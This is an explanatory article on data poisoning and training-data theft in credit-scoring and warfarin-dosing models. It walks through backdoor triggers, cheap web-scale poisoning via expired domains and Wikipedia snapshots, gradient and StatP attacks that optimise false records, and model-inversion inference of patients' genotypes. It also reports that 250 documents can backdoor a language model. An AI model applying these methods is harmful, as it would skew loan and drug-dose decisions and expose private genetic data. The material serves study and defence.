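# Data poisoning and theft of training data in machine-learning systems that make consequential decisions

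## How models decide about people, and how their training data can be attacked

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. Banks, employers, insurers, hospitals and courts use such models to estimate unknown facts about a person, such as whether she will repay a loan or what dose of a drug will suit her. The examples, called the training data, are records about other people, usually past borrowers, employees or patients. Attackers can exploit these records in two ways. Training-data theft means obtaining the records, or private facts about the people in them, without permission. Data poisoning means adding, changing or removing records to change what the model learns.

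### From past records to a decision

When a woman applies for a credit card, the model that scores her was trained on the histories of earlier borrowers. Each history becomes one training record, made up of features and a label. The features are the facts a lender could see at the time. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US non-profit FinRegLab drew up from discussions with banks, lists the usual ones: whether the person paid earlier debts on time, how much of their available credit they were using, how long their credit history was, what mix of cards, mortgages and car loans they had, and how many new accounts they had recently sought.

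The label records what happened next, in the simplest case "repaid" or "defaulted", so it becomes available only later. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, Zhao and Cochran (2025) built lending models from the files of a credit bureau and a company that collects bank-account data. They used accounts opened in 2018 and 2019 and based each account's label on twelve months of repayment.

Fitting turns the records into a rule. In logistic regression, the traditional method for credit scoring, the rule is a weighted sum:

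log(P / (1 − P)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here P is the probability of default, the x's are the applicant's features, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. The fitting program adjusts b and the weights until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible over the whole training set. It gives card use a positive weight, without anyone specifying this, because heavy users in the records defaulted more often. Each record therefore has a small influence on every later decision, and a false record has as much influence as a true one, or more if its values are extreme. Newer methods such as XGBoost, which adds together many small decision trees, can fit more complex patterns, but they learn them from the same labels.

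The lender then converts the probability into a score. On the two best-known American scales, FICO and VantageScore, scores run from 300 to 850 and a higher number means a lower risk. The lender uses cut-offs to turn the score into a decision. In an example from FinRegLab, a lender approves everyone at 700 or above, rejects everyone below 600 and looks further at the applicants in between. The score may also set the interest rate, so that a borrower at 760 pays 6% on a mortgage and a borrower at 660 pays 6.7%.

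Lending decisions depend a good deal on the fitted rule. In simulations with a 3% risk cut-off, Zhao and Cochran found that logistic regression on credit-bureau data approved about 65% of consumers, while a machine-learning model built from the same kind of data raised the approval rate for the same consumers by 2.5 percentage points. Some lenders add fixed rules or a human reviewer after the score, which can reduce the effect of a model error, while others act on the score alone.

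If the bank turns the woman down, US law requires it to tell her why. It has 30 days from her completed application, according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the federal rule for credit notices. The bank must give the principal reasons, usually no more than four, and must draw them from the factors the system actually scored. One accepted method is to pick the factors on which she scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. The bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) adds that the duty holds however complex the algorithm is, and that failing to reach the qualifying score does not count as a reason. But if false records have distorted the weight the model gives each factor, the bank's letter can accurately describe how the model scored her and still give her no hint that anything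 is wrong.

### Which decisions count as consequential

A consequential decision is one with a serious effect on a person's life. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is more exact. It covers decisions about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in seven domains: education, employment, housing, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It also covers prices and terms that are likely to shut a person out in practice. The definition excludes advertising, search, content moderation and fraud prevention. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Developers' duties under the act begin on 1 January 2027.

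The act also requires the software's output to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome, though ranking or scoring people is enough. If a score influenced a loan officer's decision, the law still applies even though she signs the final form. The seven domains do not name bail, sentencing or parole, where courts also use risk scores, but those decisions are consequential in the ordinary sense because a person's liberty is at stake.

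### Theft and poisoning

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which concerns who can read data, from integrity, which concerns who can alter it. Theft breaks confidentiality. In the simplest case, someone downloads the lender's table of past borrowers, including their names and defaults. This requires no knowledge of machine learning, and the US standards agency NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, leaves such break-ins to ordinary computer security.

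The other form of theft is inference from the finished model, and here the thief may never touch a file. Fitting bends a model towards its training records, so it often predicts them with slightly more confidence than it predicts strangers. Sometimes it goes as far as memorisation, the storing of particular records in a form that an outsider can recover. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, describe three attacks that exploit this:

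- Membership inference is working out whether a given person's record was in the training data. That can matter a great deal on its own: if a hospital trained a model only on participants in a medical trial, knowing that a neighbour took part may reveal her diagnosis.
- Attribute inference is working out an unknown fact about a person from the model and other facts about her. The attacker tries each possible value of the missing fact and keeps the one that best fits the model's output.
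- Data extraction is recovering a secret string, such as a card number, from a model trained on text.

Encrypting the records during training does not close this route, as NIST points out, because the information escapes later through the model's own answers.

Poisoning violates integrity, and it takes three forms depending on the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse for everyone. An attacker might swap some of the "repaid" and "defaulted" labels in the lender's table, so that the trained model no longer predicts risk accurately. NIST classes the result as a loss of availability because a badly degraded model is useless to its owner, even though the attacker causes the loss by corrupting the data. This form is the easiest of the three to notice because the model's scores on the usual accuracy tests fall sharply.

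Targeted poisoning changes a model's decisions about chosen people or groups while leaving its other decisions normal. For example, an attacker can add records of invented borrowers from one district who all defaulted, so that the model learns to rate applicants from that district lower. Overall accuracy may barely change, and NIST calls such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In lending, the trigger could be an odd combination of entries on the application form, such as a rare job title and an income that ends in 37. The attacker adds records with that combination and the label "repaid" to the training data. Once the model is trained, an accomplice fills in the form the same way and gets the loan, while every other applicant gets the ordinary decision. A backdoor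 requires more control than the other forms of poisoning, since the attacker must control both some of the training data and the later input.

Evasion resembles these attacks, but it involves feeding deceptive inputs to a finished model whose training data is sound. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking company ID.me, whose face recognition several US state agencies used, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or other people's photographs, mostly to obtain unemployment benefits. An evasion attack usually causes one wrong decision at a time, and the owner can correct it without retraining the model, whereas a poisoned model keeps making wrong decisions until someone rebuilds it.

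Historical bias is another problem, and it needs no attacker. FinRegLab describes a cycle in which communities with little access to credit tend to have lower scores, lenders refuse them more often, and the resulting records train the next model. To a refused applicant, bias and targeted poisoning can look identical, but the remedies differ. An engineer who finds planted records can delete them and refit the model. With historical bias, every record may be true, leaving nothing false to delete. A poisoner who targets a group that already scores badly is also somewhat harder to detect, because an investigator can attribute the low scores to historical bias.

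### Who can reach the records

*AI Data Security* (2025) starts from the premise that a model takes its logic from data, so whoever can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. The US National Security Agency issued this guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. More people are in a position to manipulate a lender's data than the lender employs.

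Staff are the first concern, because a database administrator can often both read the training table and write to it. Data vendors also hold the records before the lender does. Zhao and Cochran's models used data from a credit bureau and a bank-data aggregator, so two outside companies had handled every file before fitting began. An error or a planted record at a vendor can also spread to every client that buys the data.

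The people described in the training records can also falsify them. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of personalised medicine, where a model adjusts treatment using readings from many patients' devices. Someone who controls a few devices can submit invented readings that affect a large set of patients. A borrower has less control over her record. She can misstate her income, but the label comes from the bank's own ledger, so she must repay the loan to be labelled "repaid". Attacks in which the attacker cannot falsify the label are known as clean-label poisoning, and they typically need more false records to work.

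Anyone who can publish on a website that a developer scrapes can also poison training data, mainly for language models, which learn from web text. Some published training sets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker who buys expired domains on the list controls what later downloaders receive from them. The NSA estimates that an effective attack would cost roughly $1,000 for many such sets and as little as $60 for one. Wikipedia releases snapshots twice a month at known times, so a vandal can edit pages just before a snapshot, which will keep the edits even if editors reverse them soon after. According to one analysis that the agencies cite, this could poison as much as 6.5% of the encyclopedia.

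The last group is the users of a working system, when its owner trains on their corrections and ratings. The agencies want that feedback held to the same security standard as the original data. Jagielski and colleagues argue that regular retraining generally makes poisoning easier because each update admits new records. A dishonest administrator may be able to both steal and poison data, while a web publisher or a user who sends ratings can only add data.

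### How much the attacker knows and controls

Experiments on these attacks first specify what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training records, the features, the fitting method and the fitted weights. Researchers use this assumption to find the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model or work with similar data.

A "black-box" attacker can know considerably more in one paper than in another. The black-box attacker of Jagielski and colleagues lacks the training records and the weights, but knows the features and the fitting method and gathers a substitute set of similar records to practise on. NIST reserves "black-box" for an attacker with little beyond the ability to send queries, and places assumptions like theirs in a "gray-box" category between black-box and white-box.

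Experiments also fix how much of the data the attacker controls. The poisoning rate is the share of the final training set that is his. With n honest records and p false ones,

poisoning rate = p / (n + p)

A lender with 10,000 honest records and 500 false ones has a rate of 500/10,500, or about 4.8%. Some papers instead report the ratio of false to honest records, α = p/n, which is 5% here. The rate equals α/(1 + α), and the gap between the two measures widens as the attack grows. For example, 2,500 false records beside the 10,000 honest ones give a rate of 20% and a ratio of 25%. If the attacker alters existing records instead of adding new ones, the total stays the same and the rate is the share of records altered. Deleting records adds no false ones, so the rate can be zero even though the model has changed.

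Jagielski and colleagues note that researchers rarely consider poisoning rates above 20%, because an attacker can seldom control more than a small fraction of the data. Even 20% would be a lot of a national lender's data, so results at that rate are more relevant to a small hospital's dataset or a poorly secured vendor than to a credit bureau. For language models, a low rate can understate the risk. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes a study by Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and the success rate held steady as the models and their clean training data grew. A plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken what the model learns from the tampered documents. For that kind of attack, the number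 of poisoned documents, p, is more informative than their share of the data.

An attacker who steals training data can also use it to plan a poisoning attack. NIST observes that even read-only access to the data may be crucial for stronger white-box attacks. With a stolen table of borrowers, an attacker can fit his own copy of the lender's model and test false records on it, either by hand or with an optimisation program that searches for the most damaging ones. He can then keep the records that change the decisions he cares about. He still needs a way to get them into the real training set, such as a vendor, a corrupt employee or a batch of sham accounts. Even if the lender retrains next quarter on new records, the stolen data will still be a good guide to how the model treats them. Poisoning can also help an attacker extract data, as Tramèr and colleagues showed that planted records can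 make a model leak more about the genuine ones.

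## Warfarin dosing: inferring a patient's genes from the model

Attribute inference began with a study of the blood-thinning drug warfarin. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) took a model that predicts a patient's dose partly from her genes and ran it in reverse, using her dose as evidence about her genes. They called the technique model inversion.

### Predicting the dose

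Warfarin slows blood clotting, and doctors prescribe it to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat or a replaced heart valve. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding, which has made warfarin one of the leading causes of drug-related harm in the United States. Clinicians monitor its effect with the INR, a standardised measure of clotting time that is about 1 in an untreated person and should usually be between 2 and 3 on warfarin. In the practice that Fredrikson and colleagues describe, every patient starts on the same dose, which staff adjust over many clinic visits in the first weeks or months. The dose at which a patient's INR settles is the stable dose, which is the label in the training data.

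Two genes account for much of the difference in warfarin dose between patients. Warfarin interferes with the body's recycling of vitamin K, which clotting needs. VKORC1 affects that recycling, and CYP2C9 affects how the body breaks the drug down. Everyone has two copies of each gene. Each copy of VKORC1 has either the letter G or the letter A at the relevant position, so a person is G/G, A/G or A/A. CYP2C9 has three variants, so there are six possible combinations. Fredrikson and colleagues cite an estimate that the two genes, together with age and height, account for 54% of the variation in dose.

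The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium collected patient records from 21 sites in nine countries and looked for the best way to predict the stable dose. Linear regression did as well as more complex methods, or better. Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Overfitting*, list the inputs: age, height, weight, race, use of the heart drug amiodarone, use of drugs that speed up the liver's enzymes, and the two genes. The model has the form

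√(weekly dose in mg) = b + w₁·age + w₂·height + w₃·weight + terms for race, other drugs, VKORC1 and CYP2C9

The square root corrects for the skewed distribution of doses. Each genotype adds a fixed amount to the sum or takes one away. In the weights that Fredrikson and colleagues showed in a talk, A/A lowers the sum by about 1.70 compared with G/G. Suppose everything else about a patient adds up to 6. If she is G/G, the model recommends 6² = 36 mg a week, and if she is A/A it recommends 4.3², or about 18.5 mg. So large an effect makes the gene useful for dosing, and it also allows an attacker to reason from the dose back to the gene. (False records can shift the same weights, which makes this kind of model a target for poisoning too.)

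### Working backwards

Fredrikson and colleagues dropped the patients with missing genotypes and divided the rest into a training set of 2,644 and a validation set of 853. The consortium's records are public in de-identified form, so the experiment exposed nobody. The records stood in for the many similar datasets that hospitals keep private while publishing the models built from them.

The attacker in the experiment can query the model. He knows the target's stable dose, how common each value of each feature is among patients (studies routinely publish this) and how large the model's errors tend to be. He also knows either her basic demographics, meaning age, race, height and weight, or everything in her record except the two genes. A health insurer that pays for prescriptions might well hold that much. He then proceeds as follows:

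1. He lists every complete record that agrees with what he knows, one for each combination of the facts he lacks.
2. He asks the model for the dose it would predict from each.
3. He weights each record by the frequency of its values in the population, and by the probability of seeing the patient's real dose when the model predicts that one.
4. He adds up the weights for each genotype and picks the genotype with the largest total.

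In symbols, the score of genotype g is

score(g) = Σ P(real dose | predicted dose) × p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_d)

where the sum runs over the candidate records with genotype g and p(xᵢ) is the frequency of the i-th value. For linear regression the first factor comes from a bell curve whose width is the model's usual error, which researchers often publish beside the model. A record that leads to nearly the right dose gets a high weight.

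A small example shows the arithmetic. Say the attacker lacks only the VKORC1 genotype, so there are three candidates. Their frequencies in the population are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The probabilities of the patient's real dose under each are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, because the third genotype predicts a dose close to hers. The scores are

- 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04
- 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08
- 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

The three numbers add up to 0.24, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 17%, 33% and 50%. The probability of the third genotype, the rarest, has risen from 20% to 50%, so the attacker guesses it and is right half the time. Without the model, he would have guessed one of the two common genotypes and been right 40% of the time.

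Fredrikson and colleagues prove that no other rule makes fewer mistakes given the same information, but the proof assumes the features are independent. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, call that a very strong assumption. VKORC1 variants, for instance, are much more common in some ancestries than in others, so an attacker who knows a patient's race could start from more accurate frequencies than the overall ones.

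### How often the guesses were right

In the warfarin data the three VKORC1 genotypes are almost equally common, and always guessing the most frequent one is right for 36% of patients. The attacker, who never saw a patient record, guessed right for 58%. Fredrikson and colleagues also trained a model directly on the records just to predict the genotype, and it did only 5 points better.

For CYP2C9, however, neither the attack nor the purpose-built model was more accurate than always guessing the most common genotype, which about 75% of patients have.

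Fredrikson and colleagues then ran the attack on the 853 validation patients, whose records were not used to fit the model. VKORC1 guesses were 3 points less accurate there than in the training set, and 4 points worse on AUC, a fairer measure of how well a method finds rare values. (Their introduction gives the accuracy gap as 4 points, but their detailed results give 3.) The difference persisted on average across 100 further splits of the data (p < 0.01). So the model contains a little information specific to the patients it was trained on.

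### Differential privacy and its cost to patients

The standard defence against leaks of this kind is differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a set factor. A training method K satisfies it if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

The parameter ε, often called the privacy budget, sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.1, so a patient's record barely affects which model comes out. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148, which guarantees her very little privacy. Ordinary regression always returns the same weights for the same data, so satisfying the condition requires adding random noise, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

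Fredrikson and colleagues tested two such methods at five values of ε from 0.25 to 100. One adds noise to the function that the regression minimises, and the other produces a noisy artificial dataset to which anyone can fit a model. With noisy regression at ε of 1 or below, the attack did no better on training patients than on others, and at ε = 1 it beat the 36% baseline by only 5 percentage points. At ε = 5 the gap between the two groups reappeared, and by ε = 20 little protection remained. The artificial datasets leaked more than noisy regression at every value.

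To see how the noise would affect patients, the researchers simulated clinical trials. They drew the patients from the validation set and used a published model of how the body responds to warfarin to predict each patient's INR over 90 days under three regimes. The first started everyone on the standard 10 mg a day, the second took the starting dose from the ordinary genetic model, and the third took it from a differentially private one. The simulated clinic then adjusted each patient's dose according to their INR, as in a real trial. The researchers estimated each patient's risk of stroke and bleeding from the known rates at each INR level.

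At ε of 5 or below, the private models increased the risk of stroke, bleeding and death to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the standard fixed dose. The three regimes differed only in the first seven days, so badly chosen doses in that week caused the whole increase. The private models appeared to reduce some risks only at ε of 20 or more. No setting both stopped the attack and left patients as safe as the fixed dose, which uses no genetic data. The patients were simulated, and in 2014 randomised trials had yet to confirm that genetic dosing helps anyone, so the size of the harm is less certain than its direction.

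The result also depended on the methods then available. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015), Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same data and split, but added the noise directly to the fitted weights and limited the size of the weights. Their models were almost as accurate as ordinary regression even at ε = 0.1, and produced much less simulated harm than the 2014 method. At ε = 0.2, the mean squared error in the dose was 1.82, compared with 22.57 for the 2014 method.

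But the attack also improved. At the same ε of 0.2, it guessed VKORC1 correctly for 45% of patients when run on the new model and 35% when run on the old one. Wu and colleagues measured this on the validation patients, whom differential privacy's guarantee does not cover because their data was not used to train the model. The old method had protected these patients only through heavy noise, which can hide genotypes by obscuring the link between gene and dose but also makes the dosing less accurate.

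A high ε can make a privacy leak look worse than it is. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) reused the warfarin data and directly measured an attacker's advantage in inferring patients' VKORC1 variants. Moderate noise kept that advantage low and raised the dosing error only somewhat, although ε was still relatively high.

### Is it theft if the patient never took part?

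The 45% figure leads to the main objection to the 2014 paper. Much of the attacker's gain comes from the general biological fact that people with A/A need less warfarin, which he could use against a patient whose record nobody ever collected. In *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques*, Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer report that Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, defines private information as "secrets that you can keep by withholding your data" and distinguishes it from personal facts that can be inferred from datasets that do not include you.

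Ten privacy researchers made the same case about the US census in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). They imagine Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies from before his birth established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows he smokes can infer that his risk is high. They argue that those studies did not violate his privacy, and that "to conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy attack."

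In the 2014 experiment, an attacker without the model guessed the genotype correctly for about 36% of patients. With the model, he was right for about 55% of patients outside the training set and 58% of those in it. So about 19 points of the 22-point gain came from the population pattern and 3 from the patient's own record. Those 3 points amount to some 80 more correct guesses among the 2,644 patients in the training set. A patient who had refused to take part would have cut the attacker's chance of guessing her genotype from 58% to about 55%.

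Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, call the 3 points "negligible" and conclude that the attack is no vulnerability at all. Two of the original researchers had already moved some way in this direction. Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha count as leakage only the difference between the attacker's success on training members and on everyone else:

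advantage = P(correct guess | in the training data) − P(correct guess | not in the training data)

They also explain why the difference was small for warfarin. Their formula depends on how much the model's errors on its own patients differ from its errors on new ones, which is the measure of overfitting. For a gene with two equally common variants it is

advantage = ½ [erf(τ / (2√2·σ_S)) − erf(τ / (2√2·σ_D))]

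Here erf is a standard function derived from the bell curve, τ is how far the gene moves the prediction, σ_S is the typical error on training patients and σ_D is the typical error on others. If the two errors are equal, the advantage is zero. A linear model with a couple of dozen weights and thousands of patients can hardly overfit, so its advantage stays close to zero. But one overfitted model that Yeom and colleagues trained on the warfarin records had a typical error of 0.39 on training patients and 0.95 on others. With τ = 1, the formula then gives an advantage of about 20 points. Any such advantage also makes membership inference possible.

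So the objection is right about the 2014 headline. Most of the 22 points does not come from theft of training data, because the guess did not depend on anything the patients supplied about themselves. The guess could still harm them. An insurer who learns a woman's genotype can use it against her however he learned it. Graham Cormode's *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) had already argued that a pattern learned from a population can compromise an individual even under differential privacy. Acs and colleagues accept McSherry's distinction but still want an ethics committee to review releases, because inferences about groups can also cause harm.

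The strength of this reply depends on what the attacker already knew. Jayaraman and Evans compared attackers who had the model with attackers who had only some similar records and filled in the missing value statistically, a routine technique called imputation. In one test on Texas hospital records, each attacker picked the 100 patients they thought most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows the share each got right.

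| Similar records the attacker holds | Imputation, no model | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker who has only 50 records doubles his success if he can inspect the model's inner workings, because the model supplies the population pattern he lacked. If he has 5,000 records, the model adds almost nothing. Jayaraman and Evans found that differentially private training did not remove this risk. The risk is small for warfarin, since more than 50 papers on predicting the dose from genes had appeared by early 2013. It would matter more for a company's dosing model whose weights captured an unpublished relationship.

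### Research since 2025

Recent work mostly accepts imputation as the right comparison but disagrees about how to make it. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, repeat that the 2014 study drew the wrong conclusion, but also point out that averages like the 3-point gap can hide an attack that is useless against most people and nearly certain to succeed against a few with unusual records. Their measure lets the attacker choose whom to guess about and compares the results with those of the best predictor trained without the target's record. In their tests on moderately anonymised data, it rated as risky more than 25% of attacks that the earlier method had passed as safe. No published work appears to have applied the measure to the warfarin model, so the 3-point average could still hide a few badly exposed patients.

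*DeSIA* (2025) deals with the problem by assigning the sensitive attribute at random before running attacks on published statistics. The attacker then can't use population patterns, so whatever he gets right must come from the individual's record. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) questions comparing attacks with a rival whose own data match the training population perfectly. Attacks on models did not beat that rival, but they did beat one with realistic, slightly mismatched data, by the widest margin in groups where the sensitive attribute was easiest to infer. This supports the reply to McSherry, because real attackers seldom have perfect data. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on artificial datasets, argues that because the attacks resemble imputation, "every better imputer is a better attack". Its attacks include a general-purpose predictor for tables that needs no new training.

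A person's genes are easier to infer from a polygenic risk score than from a warfarin dose. The score adds up someone's DNA variants, each multiplied by a published weight, to estimate her chance of a disease. In *Private information leakage from polygenic risk scores* (2026), Gamze Gürsoy and Kirill Nikitin of Columbia University recover part of a person's genome from a single score. They tested 298 models of 50 variants or fewer on 2,353 people, according to the New York Genome Center's *sharing genetic risk scores can unwittingly reveal secrets*. The attack works because the weights have as many as 16 digits, so few combinations of variants can produce a given total.

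If three variants are weighted 0.137, 0.254 and 0.611, and a person can have zero, one or two copies of each, a score of 0.885 can only come from two copies of the first, none of the second and one of the third. Rounded to 0.9, the score also fits a person with no copies of the first and one each of the others. The warfarin attacker has less precise information, because he sees the dose a clinic settled on, with the model's error mixed in, while an attacker here sees the model's exact output. The person's record need not have been in the training data, but the leak still meets McSherry's test for private information, because she could have kept her genotype secret by not sharing her score.

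Some genetic models do reveal information about the people whose data trained them. Paige, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *Reconstructing Genotypes in Private Genomic Databases from Genetic Risk Scores*, compared two risk models trained on largely the same participants and could often recover the genotypes of people who were in only one of the groups. The owner might publish both models in good faith, as when a research database reruns a study after a few hundred people have joined.

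## Warfarin dosing: changing the dose with false records

An attacker who adds false records to a dosing model's training data can change the doses it recommends for future patients. Jagielski and colleagues worked out how to choose the records that would most damage a linear regression, and tested the method on the international consortium's warfarin data. Earlier research on poisoning was mostly about classifiers, such as spam filters.

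### Two nested problems

An attacker cannot judge a false record on its own. Its effect depends on the weights that the fitting program will choose once it has all the records, honest and false, so he has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the weights that best fit the combined data. The outer problem is to find, among all the sets of false records he could add, the one for which training produces the worst model. In symbols, he

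chooses D_p to maximise W(D′, θ_p), where θ_p is the θ that minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ)

Here D_tr stands for the honest training records, D_p for the false ones and ∪ for pooling the two. θ is the model's weights and constant, and θ_p is what they become after poisoning. L is the quantity that training minimises, which for linear regression is

L(D, θ) = average of (predicted dose − recorded dose)² + λ·Ω(w)

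The term Ω(w) penalises large weights to prevent overfitting, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate the penalty, LASSO adds up the absolute values of the weights, and ridge regression adds up their squares. W measures the attacker's success as the average squared error on D′, a set of genuine records.

The attacker can add only p records, and every value in them must lie within the range of the honest data. Without the limit on values, one record with an absurd dose could change a linear model's predictions by almost any amount. The attack is targeted if D′ contains only the patients he wants to harm, and indiscriminate if it contains a cross-section of patients. Jagielski and colleagues tested only indiscriminate attacks.

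### One false record

Suppose the unpoisoned training data consist of eight patients. Four lack a gene variant and need 20 mg of warfarin a week, and four carry it and need 40 mg. The model is dose = b + w·x, where x is 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else. Fitting gives b = 20 and w = 20, which predict all eight doses exactly.

The attacker adds one record, a carrier with a stable dose of 100 mg. With a single yes-or-no feature, least squares predicts the average dose of each group, so the carriers' dose becomes

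(4 × 40 + 100) / 5 = 52 mg

while the others' stays at 20 mg. One record in nine, a poisoning rate of 11%, has raised the dose of every future carrier by 30%. The model is now 12 mg out for each honest carrier and exact for everyone else, so the average squared error W over the eight honest patients is (4 × 12²) / 8 = 72.

The attacker can then look for a more harmful record. If y is the false dose, the carriers' dose is (160 + y)/5, so each extra milligram in the false record adds 0.2 mg to every carrier's dose. Raising y from 100 to 101 raises W from 72 to about 74.4, so he should raise y to the highest dose the limits allow. Making the invented patient a non-carrier raises W even more. With a false dose of 100 mg, the non-carriers' dose goes from 20 to 36 mg and W is 128.

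### Searching for the worst records

With dozens of features and many false records, nobody can do this by hand. The gradient method of Jagielski and colleagues automates the same reasoning, after rescaling every feature and dose to run from 0 to 1:

1. Copy some training records at random and replace each dose with the opposite extreme, so that a low dose becomes 1 and a high dose becomes 0.
2. Fit the model to the honest and false records together.
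3. Take one false record and calculate how a small change in each of its values would change W.
4. Move the values in the direction that raises W fastest, stopping at 0 or 1, and refit.
5. Do the same for the other false records, and go round again until W stops rising.

The third step is the difficult one, because a false record affects W only through the weights. By the chain rule,

change in W per change in record = (change in θ per change in record) × (change in W per change in θ)

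The second factor is simple to calculate. To find the first, the method uses the fact that the slope of L is zero at the fitted weights, because L is at a minimum there. The slope must be zero again after the record moves and the model refits, which gives a set of linear equations for how far the weights move. In the example above, the answer was 0.2 mg per milligram.

Earlier attacks on classifiers kept the false labels fixed and adjusted only the features. A dose can take any value, so Jagielski and colleagues adjusted it along with the features. Together with a better starting point and a better choice of D′, this raised the model's error to as much as 6.83 times the error caused by an adapted version of the older attack.

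Their equations also showed that the search keeps pushing a false dose further from the original model's prediction, and that the most damaging records tend to be at the extremes of the allowed range. This led to a faster method called StatP, for which the attacker needs only the averages of the features and the correlations between them. He draws random records from a bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations, rounds each feature to 0 or 1, queries the model for a dose, and enters the dose at the opposite end of the allowed range. On a set of peer-to-peer loans, this took about a hundredth of a second, compared with 160 seconds for the gradient method. StatP usually did somewhat less damage, but the two methods performed similarly on the warfarin data under ridge regression.

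### What happened to the doses

The warfarin dataset had 5,700 patients, and Jagielski and colleagues kept those with an INR between 2 and 3. They sampled 1,400 records and trained on a third of them, about 470. Their model had 167 columns because each category, such as a genotype, has its own column. Many of its weights therefore depended on a handful of patients, which probably made the model easier to change with false records than one with a couple of dozen weights.

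The table shows how much the recommended doses changed at a poisoning rate of 20%.

| Share of patients | LASSO: dose changed by at least | Ridge: dose changed by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | 32% |
| 75% | 93% | 88% |
| 50% | 139% | 151% |
| 25% | 224% | 274% |
| 10% | 359% | 460% |

Jagielski and colleagues describe some of these figures as averages, writing for example that 75% of patients had their dose changed "by an average of 93.49%". The figures are quantiles, however, so 93% is the smallest change within that group. The median patient in the data was due 30 mg a week, and a 139% increase would raise that to about 72 mg. The figures give the size of each change but not its direction. A dose cannot fall by more than 100%, so a change of 139% is either an overdose or a meaningless negative number. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the median change was still about 75%.

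These are predictions on a test set, and no patient took the doses. A poisoning rate of 20% would have required adding nearly 120 invented patients to the 470 real ones, and even 8% would have required about 40. A hospital that tried the model on a few dozen patients whose stable doses it already knew would immediately see that most predictions were badly wrong. The records for this check must come from a source the attacker cannot alter, because test records from the poisoned pool would include false ones too.

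The damage in published experiments is a lower limit on what an attacker with the same number of false records could do. Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025), using the same data in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, point out that earlier methods treated categories as numbers and rounded them afterwards. A real record must have exactly one VKORC1 genotype, and 38 of the 41 features in the warfarin data are categories. The paper's method gives each false record the combination of categories that pushes the prediction furthest from the record's dose. The researchers also tried to find a provably optimal attack, but a commercial solver managed this only for toy problems with at most two features of each kind and one false record.

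The same poisoning rate can damage some models much more than others. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) solved the nested problem for yes-or-no predictions on eight datasets. With 5 false records for every 100 honest ones, a model that tells malignant from benign breast biopsies lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, one that spots forged banknotes lost 13 points and a spam filter lost 26. With 20 for every 100, the biopsy model lost about 10 points. The researchers suggest possible reasons, such as how confidently the clean model classifies its cases, but they did not test them. So a hospital cannot use the warfarin figures to predict how a different dosing model would fare.

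### Attackers who have only similar data

The main experiment was white-box, but Jagielski and colleagues also ran a black-box version, in which the attacker prepared his false records on similar patients and transferred them to the real model. On the warfarin data, the transferred gradient attack did more damage than the original, by 9% for LASSO and 30% for ridge regression, while the transferred StatP attack did 3% and 7% less, respectively. Knowing less cannot make an attack stronger, so the extra damage probably comes from the search, which stops at the first peak it finds and may stop at a higher one on different data. The transferred gradient attack clearly failed in one case, against a ridge model of house prices, where it produced less than half the error of the original.

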